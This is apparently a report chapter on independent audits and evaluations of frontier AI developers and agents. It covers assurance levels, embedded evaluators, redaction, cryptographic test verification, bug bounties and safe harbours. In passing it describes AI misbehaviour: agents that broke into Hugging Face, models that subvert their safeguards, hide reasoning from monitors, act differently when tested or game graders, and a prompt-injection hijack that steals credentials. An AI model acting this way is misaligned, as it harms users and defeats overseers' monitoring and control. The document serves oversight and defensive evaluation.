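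Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the companies that build frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best available. An outsider with deep, secure access to private information would rigorously check a company's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover both the company's products and the agents that only its own staff use. An audit of products alone would have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.

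The proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL).

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit covers or can establish | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more private information | Risks across the company | Yes, as a near-term goal |
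| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | The full range of systems, processes and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally. This is feasible, since some assessors already work at that level. For the companies closest to the state of the art, whose models could do the most harm, they recommend AAL-2 as the near-term goal. AAL-2 is the highest level anyone can reach with today's methods.

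An AAL-1 audit can go wrong if the company supplies a poor selection of evidence. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack noticed that OpenAI's first batch of transcripts was too limited, but an auditor with less time or confidence might have accepted it.

Under the proposal, each audit finding would state its assumptions and lapse when one stopped being true, for instance if the developer loosened a filter. Companies would hire auditors on standard terms, which would make it harder to shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. A new body would inspect the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects American accounting firms.

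### The industry's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes three jobs for an outsider in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirming the developer's own tests, testing the same claim by a different method, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

An assessor might check a test result by repeating the test, especially if the model scored just below a danger threshold. Or the assessor might review the method, for example by asking whether a set of biology questions measures the ability to build a weapon or only general knowledge of microbes. A review of the method can't reveal mistakes in running the test, so an important result may need both checks.

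The Frontier Model Forum recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" but sets no minimum, so its members decide when to bring in an assessor and how deeply the assessor may look. The Forum points out that repeating a full set of tests is expensive and may expose company secrets, and that a model's answers vary from run to run. These difficulties are real, but they don't explain why the developer should choose the timing. A developer that can choose may call in an assessor when it expects good results, and the baseline that Brundage and colleagues want would remove that choice.

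Developers can also check one another. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results that August. A rival has the expertise to run such tests and no wish to flatter the other company, but it gains from finding faults. It may also soften its criticism if it expects the other company to test its own models next.

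### Who controls the report

An assessor's freedom to publish matters as much as its access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces clauses from the company's contracts with assessors. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the clauses, but they required an assessor to get the company's written approval before publishing its work, even if it had found a serious fault. The assessor also had to keep confidential the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract. OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and that it never tied payment to results.

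These conditions lasted into 2026. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report, a requirement METR disclosed at the top of it.

In September the leaders of both companies promised outside evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once.

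Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over the full text of reports, but removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose any major cuts it makes. The original story's sources are anonymous, so the companies' answers are firmer evidence. Anthropic's answer confirms that a new evaluator can still need its approval for a report.

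A developer can influence a report without using any formal right. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack said they had changed their report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said the company had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected what they chose to write and cut.

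Developers and assessors can also disagree about when to publish findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems an assessor finds before the assessor publishes them. This is normal for a security flaw that criminals could use. The case for delay is much weaker when the assessor has found that a published safety claim is false, because customers are relying on that claim during the delay.

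### The assessors now at work

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, named Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, as an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added METR on 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research published its own account in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as did Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

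| Assessor | Question | Access | Length and funding | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, at Anthropic | How do the models behave, and do the safeguards work? | Comparable to an employee's, with details unsettled in September | Anthropic pays | Unsettled in September |
| METR, at Anthropic | How well does Anthropic manage the risks of its models? | Six people with company laptops and internal tools | From October, with METR's own money | Anthropic cannot block a report but may remove certain kinds of information, and METR may object publicly |
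| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Do models try to undermine their own safeguards? | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Six people for four months | Two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR, at OpenAI | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward)? | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | One training run. METR takes no money from AI companies | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential information and let the assessor disclose major cuts |
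| Transluce, at OpenAI | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks from early December. OpenAI covers computing costs but pays no fee | Transluce controls the text. OpenAI may redact private information, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Goodfire is not in the table because its work is hard to count as a check on OpenAI. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. This could make OpenAI's models safer, but customers can't rely on it as an audit. The "primary audience" for the work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though Goodfire will also publish findings.

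METR has much freer terms at Anthropic than at OpenAI. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and may publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator at the top level when the report appeared, so Faculty had not yet reached it, although Anthropic had announced Faculty as an embedded evaluator a month earlier.

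Tiered access lets a company build trust with a new evaluator before showing it the most sensitive material. It also gives an evaluator with limited access a reason to avoid offending the company. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access.

### "Employee-like access" at OpenAI

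In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The November arrangements do not provide it. Transluce, which has an incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI, writes that its access "is not comparable" to that level.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She argues that employees help outsiders notice what they have overlooked. Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

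According to Mowshowitz, Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that a monitoring tool was off for a week, for example, Apollo might check the tool's logs. The rule keeps gossip out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI keep out a true statement that Apollo can't verify another way. In that case, Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

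OpenAI responds that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. This is a fair defence of the programme as a first step, but Altman did not mention a first step in his promise, and a company can give an assessor a Slack account without industry standards.

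The assessments are also narrow in scope. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment covers less than METR had proposed. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI wrote the footnote. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks the four assessors are well chosen, but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

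The most serious restriction may be the one on Transluce, which can test at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use but cannot publish the results. The public will not learn what it finds, even though several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least question the company's managers about them.

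This autumn OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in his last week he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were having those conversations at all.

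Dismissed employees may judge their former employer harshly, and outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified. But Transluce's description supports their account of access. The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking candidly to assessors, even where the rules allow it.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic's choice of Accenture raises a different problem, because Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt the models that its subsidiary now evaluates. Nine months before choosing the firm, Anthropic announced a large commercial partnership with it (Anthropic, 2025). The two companies created a joint business group, planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and launched a product for corporate technology chiefs that relies on Claude Code.

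On the day Anthropic announced Accenture's evaluation, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on evaluators' independence. They want evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with leading AI companies, AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. Accenture appears not to meet that condition. Staff at its subsidiary Faculty may be scrupulous, but a damaging report on Claude could cost Accenture sales.

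Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. The companies' joint business group would remain a conflict of interest even if a government paid for the evaluation, and neither point addresses it. In its October announcement, Anthropic lists independence among the things an evaluator needs and says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

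METR avoids the problem of payment by taking no money from AI companies or their executives. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, where the people best able to evaluate a leading developer have often worked with one.

### When the evidence is secret

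A METR report published on 5 November shows how much redaction can matter, even when the company cooperates. METR used internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) gives the main finding, that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

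METR warns in the first paragraph of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert's opinion on it would have helped.

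Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger that worried METR. That is a stronger reason than embarrassment, and the published conclusion was already unflattering to Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement here, much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's.

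McCandlish also says that this study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Under METR's newer terms, Anthropic may ask for removals only in narrow categories, including customer data, legal advice and details of a model's architecture. METR's next reports should show whether these terms keep more of the evidence in.

### Testing a claim: Apollo's four questions

Engineers in other industries often write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose the vendor of Porter, the invented purchasing agent, claims that Porter cannot spend more than the user has approved. The vendor argues that the bank rejects any payment without a code, and that only the user receives the code. As evidence, the vendor provides the software and a set of failed test payments. An assessor would look for unstated assumptions,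 such as that Porter cannot change the amount after the user has entered the code. If it can, the claim may be false even if all the evidence is accurate.

Apollo Research will examine four claims about subversion by OpenAI's models. Subversion means a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment, or the controls on any of them. As Mowshowitz quotes them, the claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

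1. To check whether training encouraged subversion, an assessor can look for cases in which the scoring software rewarded a model for getting around a control. It can also run the same test on copies of the model saved at different stages, since a rate that rises as training continues suggests that training is responsible. Apollo has some experience here. Its earlier work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour whatever the grader seems to want over the user's instructions as training goes on.

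2. To check whether tests bring out subversion, the assessor designs its own tests instead of repeating OpenAI's. A clean result is only modest reassurance, because Apollo and OpenAI have also found that models behave differently when they are aware of a test.

3. For internal use, the assessor can search real records, which avoids the problem of artificial tests. But it will find only attempts that somebody recorded and that look suspicious to the person or software searching.

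4. To check whether monitors would detect the reasoning, the assessor can plant examples of subversion in the records and count how many the monitor catches.

The strength of the third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose the monitor catches 45 of 50 planted examples, or 90%, and has never flagged a real attempt. At that rate, the chance of it missing ten independent attempts would be one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰). But a model trying to avoid detection might disguise its reasoning better than the assessor's examples did. If the monitor caught only 20% of disguised attempts, it would miss all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so the absence of flags would be much weaker evidence that the model had made no attempts.

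Small doubts also add up. If OpenAI's argument needed all four claims to be true, and an assessor were 90% sure of each, the assessor could be only about 66% sure of the whole argument (0.9⁴), assuming the claims are independent. A well-built safety case reduces this problem by giving several separate reasons for the same conclusion, so that the conclusion still has support if one reason fails.

Apollo's questions concern models at OpenAI rather than the agents customers buy. Even if all four had favourable answers, a customer would not know whether a particular agent asks for approval before spending money.

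### What obliges a developer to let anyone in

Most of these arrangements rest on promises and contracts. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September, includes independent evaluation among its four measures. The one-page accord is voluntary and, as Reuters notes, does not specify how to conduct the reviews. OpenAI presents its November programme as support for its commitments under the accord. Since the accord sets no standard of access, almost any outside review would qualify.

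Government testers can face the same obstacle as private ones. Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test whether GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked before OpenAI released the model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that it had fixed an earlier problem and that its own external testers had confirmed the final version blocked every verified serious attack, but customers had no way to check this themselves.

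California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. The law does not specify what those outsiders must be allowed to see or what they may publish. A developer could promise specific terms in its safety framework, but the promise would then be enforceable.

The European Commission has much stronger powers, which don't depend on a developer's invitation. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents don't show whether a developer complies, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission still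 needs enough skilled staff to use these powers.

The Commission can also supervise an agent if the same company built the agent and its model. That would cover ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, but not Porter, which runs on another developer's model. National authorities supervise vendors like Porter's. The Act's strictest rules for AI products apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, not to buying office supplies. A customer who wants an outsider to examine Porter will probably have to ask for it in the contract.

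## Can technical proofs or open testing reduce the need to trust an auditor?

Readers who can't see an assessor's evidence have to trust the assessor, as they do with METR's redacted report on Anthropic's research. Cryptography can reduce the need for that trust by letting anyone check which model took a test and what it scored. Open testing lets strangers attack the agent, so customers don't have to rely on one tester chosen by the vendor. Neither approach can show that an agent is safe. Two demonstrations of cryptographic proofs, from 2024 and 2025, also used much smaller models than those behind commercial agents.

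### Claims that outsiders can check

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) calls a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable and people can use evidence and arguments to judge how likely it is to be true. "Porter failed 4 of 1,000 injection tests" meets that definition. The report compares AI with aviation, where passengers rely on technology, laws and institutions rather than a manufacturer's publicity about safety. Miles Brundage, who later led the proposal for frontier AI audits, was at OpenAI at the time.

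Four of the ten mechanisms the report recommends are institutional: outside audits, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), rewards for reporting safety flaws, and sharing of incidents. All four exist in some form today, but developers still largely decide when and how to use them.

Progress on the technical mechanisms is more uneven. OpenAI's records were detailed enough for outsiders to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack, but those outsiders needed an invitation to see them. Goodfire is studying the internal workings of OpenAI's models, though researchers still can't reliably read a model's aims. Secure hardware for audits exists as a working prototype. The other three mechanisms concern data privacy, measuring computing power and giving academics more of it, and are less directly relevant to whether an agent is safe.

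### Publishing a hash before the test

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A common type turns any file, from a one-page plan to an entire model, into a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

Suppose Porter's vendor writes a test plan containing 1,000 malicious emails, the scoring rule and the hash of the model. Before running the tests, it publishes the plan's hash on a site that records the date. Afterwards it publishes the plan or gives it to an assessor, who recomputes the hash. If the hashes match, the vendor can't have dropped the 50 most successful emails from the plan or loosened the scoring rule after seeing the results.

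The vendor should add a long random string to anything short enough to guess before hashing it. If the vendor hashed only the number of failures, anyone could hash every number from 0 to 1,000 and see which one matched.

Publishing a hash of the test plan before testing costs almost nothing, but it proves the least. A matching hash doesn't show that the vendor ran the tests or counted the failures honestly, so customers still have to trust the vendor or an assessor on both. The vendor could also publish hashes of ten plans and reveal only the plan with the best result. If it had to number its plans in a public list, readers could see that nine were missing and ask about them.

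### Running the test in secure hardware

An enclave is a sealed part of a computer with encrypted memory, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs inside it. The hardware also holds a secret signing key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to run tests for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other:

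1. The auditor agrees on the test code and data with a regulator.
2. The enclave starts from publicly available software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement that links this key to a hash of the software.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the tests, so neither sees the other's material.
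4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the tests in a sandbox and produces a single overall score.
5. The hardware signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

An outside tester could therefore keep its attacks secret from the developer and still prove which set it had used.

The Cambridge team's prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (weights), in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as the $0.12 for running an uncompressed copy on an ordinary graphics chip. The paper gives a lower multiple, 21.7, but that matches the cost of running the model on an ordinary processor without the enclave. Speed was a bigger problem, because the enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second and the graphics chip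 produced 202. If Porter's model wrote 2,000 tokens in each of 1,000 tests, the run would cost about $116 in the enclave instead of $2.40, and take over 12 days instead of less than three hours.

Compression also changed the model, lowering its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. An enclave can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but a good safety result for the compressed model may not hold for the original.

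Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times, though they did not test this. They also noted that this protection did not yet work across several chips, which very large models need.

An enclave spares customers from taking the auditor's word for the score, but they must still trust the maker of the secure hardware, in this case Amazon. Researchers have found ways to attack such hardware. Running the same test on several makers' hardware would let readers choose which maker to trust, but breaking any one of the enclaves could leak the model or the tests.

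### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to show that a model with secret weights produced a given set of answers.

The developer converts the model into a long list of arithmetic operations. Software then generates a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them. The developer runs each test as usual and records the input and output. It then uses the large key to prove that a model whose weights have a certain hash produces that output from that input. The developer can publish all the proofs, or combine them into a single proof of the score that keeps the individual answers private. Anyone with the small key can check either.

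The proofs are fast to check but extremely slow to make. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, one proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to make and less than three seconds to check. The large key filled 219 gigabytes. Because each token needs its own proof, proving the 2 million tokens in Porter's test would take about 176 years of computing even with this tiny model, although many machines could share the work. The largest of the team's example models, which generated pictures of faces, had about 1.07 million parameters. The Llama model that ran in the enclave is about 7,500 times larger than that.

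These figures date from 2024, and newer methods may be faster. With zero-knowledge proofs, customers don't need to trust an auditor or a hardware maker about the score. They still have to trust the proof software and a one-time set-up file. The file's makers could forge proofs if they kept the secret numbers used to create it.

### "This agent failed 4 of 1,000 injection tests"

Suppose Porter's vendor publishes this claim with a proof. The table shows which parts of it each method could establish.

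| Part of the claim | Hash published first | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor used these 1,000 tests | Only that it planned to | Yes | Yes |
| This model took them | Only that the vendor named it | Yes | Yes |
| There were 4 failures under the stated scoring rule | No | Yes | Yes, if the scoring is simple enough to prove or readers can see the answers |
| The tests and the scoring rule were good | No | No | No |
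| Customers receive this model | No | Only with a further proof for each answer | Only with a further proof for each answer |
| Customers receive the same scaffold | No | Not demonstrated | Not demonstrated |

A proof can be valid even if the test result it supports is useless. The vendor might have used 1,000 slight variations of one old attack, or counted a failure only when money left the customer's account. Nasr and colleagues found defences that stopped fixed attacks but failed against adaptive ones, and a proof of the fixed-attack results would still have been valid. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof of this kind is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

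The vendor could also run several tests, each with a valid proof, and publicise only the best result. A complete public log would expose this, but Schnabl and colleagues do not try to defend against attacks that block communication, so whoever runs the machine might be able to disconnect it before a bad score reaches the log. The vendor could address this suspicion by publishing a hash of each test plan before running it, because readers would then notice if a plan had no result.

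Both teams suggest ways to show that customers receive the tested model. In the Cambridge design, the enclave loads only a model whose hash matches the tested one's, and each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model and its score, so customers would notice an unannounced change of model. South and colleagues would let a customer who has received an answer challenge the provider to prove that it came from the tested model. If a provider sent a tenth of its requests to another model, 30 random challenges would catch it about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰).

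But these proofs cover a model that turns a prompt into an answer, and Porter also includes a scaffold. Its vendor could delete the payment filter or add a new tool without changing the model's hash. The vendor could put some of the scaffold inside the enclave, but the bank and the suppliers' websites would remain outside. It also has no copy of the model's weights, so it would need the company that developed the model to take part.

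ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signs its web requests, which shows that cryptography can work in a finished agent, but the signatures identify only the sender. The enclave and zero-knowledge systems are research demonstrations on models, not agent products.

### What bug bounties pay for

Open testing can reveal what a vendor's own tests missed. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find and report flaws. If someone reports an email that hijacks Porter half the time, customers learn that the 1,000 tests left out an important attack, even if the vendor proved its score.

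Large developers already run bug bounties that cover agents, but they pay for different things. OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a much narrower scheme. Google launched its scheme in October 2025 (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). Microsoft publishes exclusions for its Copilot bounty.

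| Programme | Agent failures it accepts | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hidden text that hijacks an agent and causes harm at least 50% of the time, and other agent actions with plausible and material harm | Jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns |
| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak private information | Jailbreaks, alignment problems and some prompt injection |
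| Microsoft | Case by case | Usually, prompt injection that affects only the attacker, and types of flaw for which Microsoft is already investigating broad fixes |
| Anthropic's model safety programme | None, because it pays for universal jailbreaks (methods that work on many questions) that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Ordinary security flaws, which Anthropic handles separately |

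Google's AI bounty program probably excludes prompt injections that only change what a model writes and pays for those that cause harmful actions. SecurityWeek reports that prompt injection is out of scope, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two injections among Google's own examples of qualifying bugs. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

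OpenAI's 50% rule lets its staff reproduce a reported attack without hundreds of attempts, but it excludes some attacks that could do great damage. An email that hijacks an agent 20% of the time falls below the threshold, yet a criminal who sent it to 10,000 users would hijack about 2,000 agents. OpenAI may still pay for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to harm and the company can take specific steps to fix it.

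Bounties mostly reward people who find ways for an attacker to harm a user. Many agent failures, such as Operator's purchase of eggs or the deletion of PocketOS's database, involve no attacker. OpenAI's bounty category for other harmful actions could cover such cases, though the $31 egg bill might not count as "material" harm.

A reproducible report proves that a weakness existed in a particular version, but a lack of reports proves much less because outsiders don't know how many people looked or how hard they tried. A vendor could make a lack of reports more informative by publishing how many people took part, how many hours they spent and how many valid reports they submitted.

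### Who hears about a flaw

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the company time to fix it, usually 90 days, before publishing. Customers benefit from the fix, but those still running an old version also need to know that the flaw exists.

That second step failed for three coding tools, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. The researcher Aonan Guan used hidden instructions to hijack agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub and steal access credentials. Anthropic rated the flaw in its tool critical, at 9.4, and paid $100. GitHub first said it couldn't reproduce the problem in its own tool, then paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed amount.

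None of the three companies issued a public advisory or a CVE, an identifier in a public catalogue of software flaws. Security scanners use CVEs to warn customers about outdated software, so the scanners could not flag these tools. Anthropic added to the security advice in its documentation, but customers would have had to reread it to notice.

Companies have some reason to be cautious about disclosing prompt injection flaws. The Next Web notes that the industry has no established way to disclose them and that developers can often only partly fix them. But a company can tell customers which versions are vulnerable without publishing the malicious text.

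The terms of a bounty can also keep a flaw secret. Participants in Anthropic's model safety programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they need the company's consent to publish a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it. Secrecy is easier to defend for information about biological weapons than for a flaw that makes an agent leak passwords. In either case, customers depend on the company to tell them what testers found.

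### Protection for good-faith researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. The paper also describes researchers choosing milder attacks, or staying away from tools, to avoid trouble. This evidence comes from informal discussions among researchers who would benefit from more protection, but it also leaves out people who gave up on such work.

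Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, such as respecting other people's data and reporting flaws promptly. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to close those researchers' accounts, with an independent appeal if a company does so anyway. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

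Under the proposal, protection would depend on what a person did, so someone who stole data would lose protection even if they claimed to be a researcher. But a company's promise can't prevent a criminal prosecution. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but testing an AI system for harmful behaviour may not count as security research.

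OpenAI widened its safe harbour after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. Until May 2026, Anthropic's disclosure policy excluded adversarial testing of its models, although it invited reports of jailbreaks by email (Anthropic, 2026). The policy also gave Anthropic "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had criticised that kind of clause two years earlier because it lets the company whose product failed decide whether the researcher deserves protection. Anthropic has since moved jailbreak reports to a new bounty programme.

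In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. A company that does so agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. Under HackerOne's guidance, a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and can't withdraw the protection afterwards.

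The safe harbour is voluntary and doesn't change which flaws a company's bounty covers. It applies only to AI systems the company owns or controls. Porter's vendor could authorise researchers to attack Porter, but the malicious text would also reach another developer's model, and that developer could still enforce its own terms against the researchers.
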